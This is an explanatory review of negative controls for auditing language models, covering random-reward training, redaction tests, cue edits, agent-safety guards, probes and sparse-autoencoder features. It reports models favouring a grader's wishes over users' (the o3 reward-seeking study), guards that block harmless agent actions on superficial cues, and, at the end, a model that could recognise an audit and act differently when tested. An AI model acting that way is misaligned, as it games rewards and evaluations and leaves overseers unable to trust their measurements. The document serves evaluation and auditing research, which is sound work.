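If a language model has already seen a benchmark's questions, further training may raise its score only by making it better at recalling the answers. Developers often take the higher score as proof that the training taught the model something. A negative control for training repeats the same procedure but leaves out the part that could teach the model something. Researchers have built similar controls for trained models' behaviour and internal activity.

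### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Reinforcement learning is a common way to improve a model's mathematics. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the answers that scored above their group's average more likely. Shao and colleagues assigned the rewards by coin toss instead. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty rewards, reports that training with these random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

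In this experiment, correct feedback is the exposure and the benchmark score is the outcome. The random reward is a negative-control exposure, because it cannot teach a model which answers are right. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by swapping the answer key for a different one. With the same random draws, the training run would go through exactly the same steps, because none of them depends on the key. Training with random rewards and training with correct feedback also share many other things that could raise the score, such as the practice problems, the instructions and the chance to learn the expected answer format.

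The gain from correct rewards, 29.1 points, is 7.7 points larger than the gain from random rewards. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of correct feedback, because the two kinds of training differ in other ways too. When every answer in a group gets the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that group. With correct rewards, this happens whenever the model solves an easy problem every time. When a fair coin decides each reward and a group has 16 answers, it happens about once in 33,000 groups, so random rewards produce more updates. The two gains may also overlap, since both models could have learned the same answer format.

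### Memory, clipping or strength

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the random rewards helped Qwen recall problems from its training data. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
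| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last two benchmarks were released after the Qwen model. Given the same truncated MATH-500 problems, Qwen produced the right final answer 53.6% of the time, which is hard to explain unless it had memorised the problems.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen on 700 of them. Only correct rewards gave steady gains. Random rewards gave small, unstable improvements at best, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance. They concluded that this ruled out general mathematical strength as the explanation. But the arithmetic problems also differ from MATH-500 in other ways. None are word problems, their answers are long decimals, and the correct reward was a sliding scale instead of 1 or 0. Random rewards might fail on them for any of these reasons.

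Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the recall inside the model. As training with incorrect rewards went on, Qwen predicted the MATH-500 answers better but the full text worse. Llama and OLMo got worse at both. The researchers also copied internal activity from the trained Qwen model into the original one, a layer at a time, and traced the recovered answers to a few middle layers. Copying activity in Llama recovered almost nothing. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards, which is a weakness because that group may also include questions the model could already solve but had answered in the wrong format.

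A second explanation is clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word), typically to 20% in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the bounds are 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper bound is 1.02, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so only the lower bound can take effect. Under random updates, the model therefore drifts towards outputs that were already likely, including memorised answers.

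Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. The model often improved when they switched clipping off, so clipping can't be necessary for the gain. They also calculated that the correction from clipping is at most about one-seventeenth the size of the unclipped update. This calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment, because under random rewards the unclipped updates tend to cancel, while even a small bias from clipping can accumulate.

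Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. They define the damage as the advantage that right answers would have had under correct rewards, minus the advantage they get from the coin tosses. If c of G answers are right, the expected damage is

c × (G − c) / G.

With 16 answers, the expected damage is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are. This equals the entire advantage that correct rewards would have given the right answers, so on average random rewards do not favour right answers, however strong the model. The formula may explain why strong models fluctuate less during training, but not why they improve.

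Chen and colleagues found gains outside the Qwen-Math family. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a teacher model's reasoning rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, after which training without clipping became unstable. They take this as evidence that contamination did not cause the gain, but also report contamination on MATH-500 in both the original Llama model and the teacher. A smaller Qwen-Math model, which may also be contaminated, gained much less. Contamination is therefore not enough for a large gain, though it may have contributed to the Llama result.

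The best evidence that random rewards can raise scores without leaked problems comes from Mao and colleagues. They used synthetic grade-school problems to test published checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2 from different stages of its training. The checkpoint from the end of general pre-training solved 2.5% of the problems. Training with correct rewards raised this score by an average of 79.5 points, and training with random rewards raised it by an average of 4.3. After a little more training on selected, task-focused text, the model started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised its score by an average of 26.8 points.

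That average came mostly from four of eight runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across the 12 checkpoints from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. The problems were new, but the task-focused text may have contained many like them.

Mao and colleagues also trained the two checkpoints on the same answers with the same coin tosses. On answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points and the later one gained 4.5. On answers written by the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. Since the training data was identical, the difference in gains on each set of answers must come from the checkpoint being trained.

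In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised a checkpoint's score from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no score rose above 23%. The model had no maths problems to learn from in either case, so the training probably made it better at using a skill it already had, perhaps by producing answers more consistently.

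The proof that random rewards contain no information about correctness applies only to a run chosen in advance. Picking the best of 32 runs by test score uses the answer key, so the average across runs is better evidence than the best run.

Contamination remains the most plausible explanation for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but it cannot explain all the gains on synthetic problems. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting results for random rewards and for rewards that depend only on format, testing more than one family of models, and using benchmarks newer than the model. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

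### Scrambled and redacted text

An auditor can test a finished model by altering its input, without retraining it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* lists scrambled text among its checks on models that predict which stories, jokes or papers people will prefer. Scrambling the words of a story destroys its plot but keeps its length, vocabulary and some evidence of its topic. If the model still predicts the story's popularity, part of its performance comes from these features.

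But not all of them are confounders. Good writers choose their words well, so a model may be right to respond to vocabulary. A low score on scrambled text is also ambiguous, as it is for masked X-rays. In the same study, correcting for about 70 spurious features lowered the AUC for predicting upvotes on Reddit stories from 0.79 to about 0.74. Extrapolating to features the search had missed gave a lower limit of 0.73. Most of the model's advantage over chance therefore remained after correcting for known cues, which a single scrambled-text test could not have shown.

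Redaction is more precise because the auditor removes one suspected cue and leaves the rest of the text readable. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used it in *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* to test a version of Qwen3-4B. They had trained the model to predict, from the output of five analysis tools, whether a receptor on an immune cell will bind to a peptide, a short fragment of protein. Its AUC was 0.81 on peptides absent from the training data, compared with 0.49 for a model without the tools' output. The difference looked like evidence that the model could reason from biological measurements.

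To look for shortcuts, they trained a simple text classifier on the output of each tool separately. The classifier scored near chance on four of the tools but reached an AUC of 0.64 on the fifth, whose output included a file name with the database number of the molecular structure. Some ranges of these numbers contained more binding pairs than others, and the first two digits alone gave an AUC of 0.70. A classifier given all five outputs scored only 0.49, because the irrelevant text obscured the cue.

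This shows that the cue was available. Liu and colleagues tested whether the language model relied on it by removing different parts of the prompt and rerunning the same model.

| Removed from the prompt | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.81 |
| Database numbers | 0.50 |
| Peptide sequence | 0.82 |
| Headings, tags and field names | 0.52 |

Redacting the peptide controls for the disruption that any redaction causes. It took slightly more replacements than removing the database numbers and had no measurable effect. Binding depends on the peptide, so a model that understood the task should have needed it, unless the tools' output conveyed the same information.

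In the bottom row, removing the headings and tags left the database numbers mostly intact but reduced performance almost as much, so the model was also sensitive to unfamiliar formatting. However, that redaction changed about 70 times as much text, and the database numbers are still the most likely source of the model's success. Swapping the numbers between binding and non-binding pairs would test this further while keeping the prompts normal in appearance. If the model relies on the numbers, its predictions should follow them.

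### Edits that remove one cue

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the whole sequence from finding a cue to testing whether a model uses it. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, on a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their method has four main steps:

1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false.
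2. A statistical test keeps the patterns associated with a label, and a second test repeats the comparison on separate data.
3. The method checks whether the classifier chooses the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model makes a small edit that removes the pattern and preserves the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by enough, the method counts the pattern as one that the classifier uses.

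Ten patterns survived the statistical tests. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa. One pattern had an odds ratio of 10 with the "contradiction" label, but the test did not show that either classifier used it. Ranking patterns by how well they predicted the labels would have put that one near the top.

The edits also gave a useful null result on film reviews and similar texts. Words such as "wonderful" predict a positive label, but none of the 13 testable patterns passed. An edit that preserves sentiment has to replace a positive word with another expression of approval, so a classifier that responds to sentiment should hardly change its answer.

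The researchers checked 100 accepted edits by hand and found that 94 preserved the correct label. Some edits removed several patterns at once, so the effect of such an edit is an upper limit on the effect of any one of those patterns. Rewording a sentence may also change a classifier's confidence even when no cue is removed. A placebo edit, which changes the text but leaves the cue in place, can measure this.

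### Cues in agent-safety benchmarks

*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) used such a placebo to audit guards, models that decide whether to block an AI agent's next action. In one benchmark, a single crude property of the records separated attacks from honest work with an AUC of 0.91. In another, a rule that memorised one field of each record did well, but not when tested on a kind of task it had not seen. A guard could therefore score well without assessing risk, though these results do not show that any guard did.

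The researchers therefore compared three measurements: how well a cue predicts the labels, how strongly it is associated with a guard's decisions, and how those decisions change when someone edits only the cue. A guard built on Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74% of the harmless actions whose records contained one cue, compared with less than 1% of the other harmless actions. But in a smaller set of records chosen for editing, rewording the cue lowered the share of harmless actions blocked by 17 percentage points, and a placebo edit that changed only the formatting lowered it by 3. For a guard built on GPT-5.6 Luna, the association was 10 percentage points and rewording had no effect.

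The large association is therefore weak evidence of the size of the effect. However, the edit reworded the cue instead of deleting it, so the first guard may have relied on the cue more than the 17 points suggest. All the harmful actions in the edited set stayed blocked, and the changes affected only false alarms. No one had independently checked that the edited records meant the same thing to a human reader.

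### What the grader wants and what users want

During reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards by satisfying a grader, which usually approves of the same things as the users. When they agree, a model that has learned to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that has learned to help users, so an auditor has no cases that distinguish the two. The same problem arises when one hospital supplies all the diseased patients and another supplies all the healthy ones.

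In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions acted more in line with what they had been taught the grader wanted than earlier versions did.

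This is like testing a model on data in which the link between hospital and disease has changed, but the researchers changed the model's beliefs instead of the cases. The versions compared come from a single run, so differences in architecture can't explain the trend. But the trend is evidence of growing reliance on the grader's wishes only if the early and late versions learned the new beliefs equally well. The design also has to pair each behaviour with the grader as often as with the users, because a model might favour one behaviour for another reason.

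### Random labels for probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. If a probe can identify nouns and verbs, the model may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned them from its own training labels. To distinguish these cases, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed also training the probe on a control task, in which each word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

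For example, a probe with 97% accuracy on parts of speech and 92% on the random labels would have a selectivity of only 5 points. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of ELMo, an early language model, had low selectivity. Probes of its first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but probes of its second layer were much more selective.

The random labels are a negative-control outcome. They share the suspected bias because a probe could learn both them and many of the real labels by memorising words, since most words usually have the same part of speech each time they appear. They would be a poor control for a probe of whether sentences are true, because the truth of a sentence seldom depends on one word. That probe might instead learn the topic, so its control labels would have to be related to topic.

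High selectivity still shows only availability. To test reliance, researchers have to intervene on the activity and see what changes.

### Sixteen null features

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) compares descriptive tests with interventions of this kind. One experiment examined claims that a particular mapping translates the activity of one language model into that of another. Rotating the mapping at random ruined the translation but didn't change a common similarity score, which compares the two sets of activity as a whole and ignores the mapping. A test that accepted a mapping if it had either a high similarity score or a good fit accepted 12 of 20 null evaluations. The researchers then changed the activity in one model, used the mapping to carry the change across to the other, and compared the effects on the two models' outputs. This test rejected every null and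 accepted all four genuine mappings.

A second experiment used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into thousands of features, most of them inactive at any moment. Researchers often name a feature after whatever tends to appear when it is active. Here, a feature passed the enrichment test if some word was more than four times as common as usual when the feature was active. The nulls were random directions, scrambled features, noisy copies of real features and features that were almost never active. Each of four layers had one null of each kind, and the enrichment test rejected all 16.

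The researchers then took the 150 most enriched features from each layer and subtracted each feature's contribution from the model's activity. They counted a feature as supported if subtracting it harmed the prediction of its associated word significantly more than the prediction of other words. As controls, they tested features with similar levels of activity on the same words. Of the 405 features they could compare with a control, 45% were supported (95% confidence interval 29% to 58%), compared with 0.5% of the controls.

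Enrichment is therefore a useful guide, but rejecting all 16 nulls is weak evidence that the features that pass are meaningful, because the nulls were too easy to reject. Even the noisy copies had lost most of the original features' enrichment, so they lacked the bias that makes a real feature look meaningful. A harder null would be a feature that is often active near a certain word because of the topic but does not affect the prediction of that word.

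The other 55% of features may still be meaningful, because another feature might compensate when one is missing, or the effect might be too small to detect. The test seems cautious, because about 2.5% of features with no specific effect should pass its cut-off, and far fewer controls did. The share of supported features ranged from 24% to 58% across layers.

### Which conditions large systems break

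The tests developed for epidemiology and medical imaging depend on five conditions: the auditor has named and measured the confounder, the cases are exchangeable, the control shares the bias, the model stays fixed, and there are enough independent cases. Language models affect each condition differently.

Confounders are much harder to name for language models than for X-rays, where an auditor can list hospitals, scanners and patient characteristics. Automated searches help but miss some. In a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, people had also marked eight demographic identities. UNMASK found cues for six of them without access to those annotations, but missed "male" and "female". It can also find only patterns that a short piece of code can express, which excludes many differences in tone and style. The random rewards revealed an influence that nobody had named, but researchers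 have disagreed for more than a year about what it is.

Exchangeability is easier to arrange when the auditor controls the training, because they can assign rewards by coin toss or choose the training texts at random. Existing benchmarks, however, often contain many records from the same task. In one of the agent-safety benchmarks, harmful interactions had about seven records each and harmless ones fewer than two. The auditor should therefore shuffle whole interactions, just as they would keep several X-rays from one patient together.

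Controls on language models fail the requirement to share the bias more often than they fail the other four. Scrambling a story removes the intended signal but also makes the text unlike a model's normal input. A random direction lacks the feature's meaning, but it also lacks the statistical structure that could make a meaningless feature look important. Small edits with a placebo come closest to meeting the requirement, because the original, edited and placebo versions are nearly the same. However, the auditor has to name the cue first, so these controls are available only for confounders that someone already suspects.

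An auditor who has a copy of the model can easily keep it fixed, but a company can change a hosted model between two calls, and even an unchanged model may give different answers to the same prompt. Demirkiran and Ernstberger dealt with this by running every version of each record three times and mixing the original, edited and placebo versions together, so that a change in the service during the experiment would have affected them all about equally. Controls that involve training, such as random rewards and to some extent contrastive beliefs, produce a new model, so the findings apply to the original only by inference.

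Many outputs can amount to only a few independent cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's errors on eight answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, although the difficulty of the problem may explain part of that correlation. By the usual formula for correlated samples, eight such answers provide about as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7 independent ones. Gupta and Joshi also cite a finding that the votes of nine leading models, used as judges, were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

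When a claim is about training, each training run counts as one independent case. Mao and colleagues saw large gains in four of eight runs at one checkpoint, so the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion of runs with large gains is 16% to 84%. The independent cases for a claim about language models in general are model families, and most studies include only a few.

Testing many cues creates another problem. An auditor who tests 1,000 harmless cues with a cut-off of 0.05 should expect about 50 false positives. Ravuru and Srivastava use the Benjamini–Hochberg method to limit them. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k with a p-value of at most

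(k / m) × q,

and flags the k cues up to that rank. Under suitable assumptions, the expected share of false positives among the flagged cues is then at most q. With 1,000 cues and q = 0.05, a single flagged cue needs a p-value of 0.00005, but if 100 cues pass, the hundredth needs only 0.005.

This correction accounts for chance but not for bias. If topic confounds every comparison, cues that only reflect the topic will still pass a stricter cut-off, especially in a large dataset. The correction also can't help with cues that the search cannot express. In one part of a dataset of human preferences, none of 95 candidate cues was significant, but Ravuru and Srivastava note that the data may still contain cues that the search could not express.

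Finally, a language model may recognise that it is being tested, because scrambled stories and placeholders in the middle of a file name are rare outside audits. If the model is more careful when it encounters them, it could pass the audit and still rely on the cue in ordinary use. An auditor can partly check for this with a blind baseline, a classifier that reads only the inputs. If the classifier cannot tell edited inputs from originals, the edits probably don't reveal the test. The original benchmark questions might still reveal it, so it is safer to edit requests from real users.
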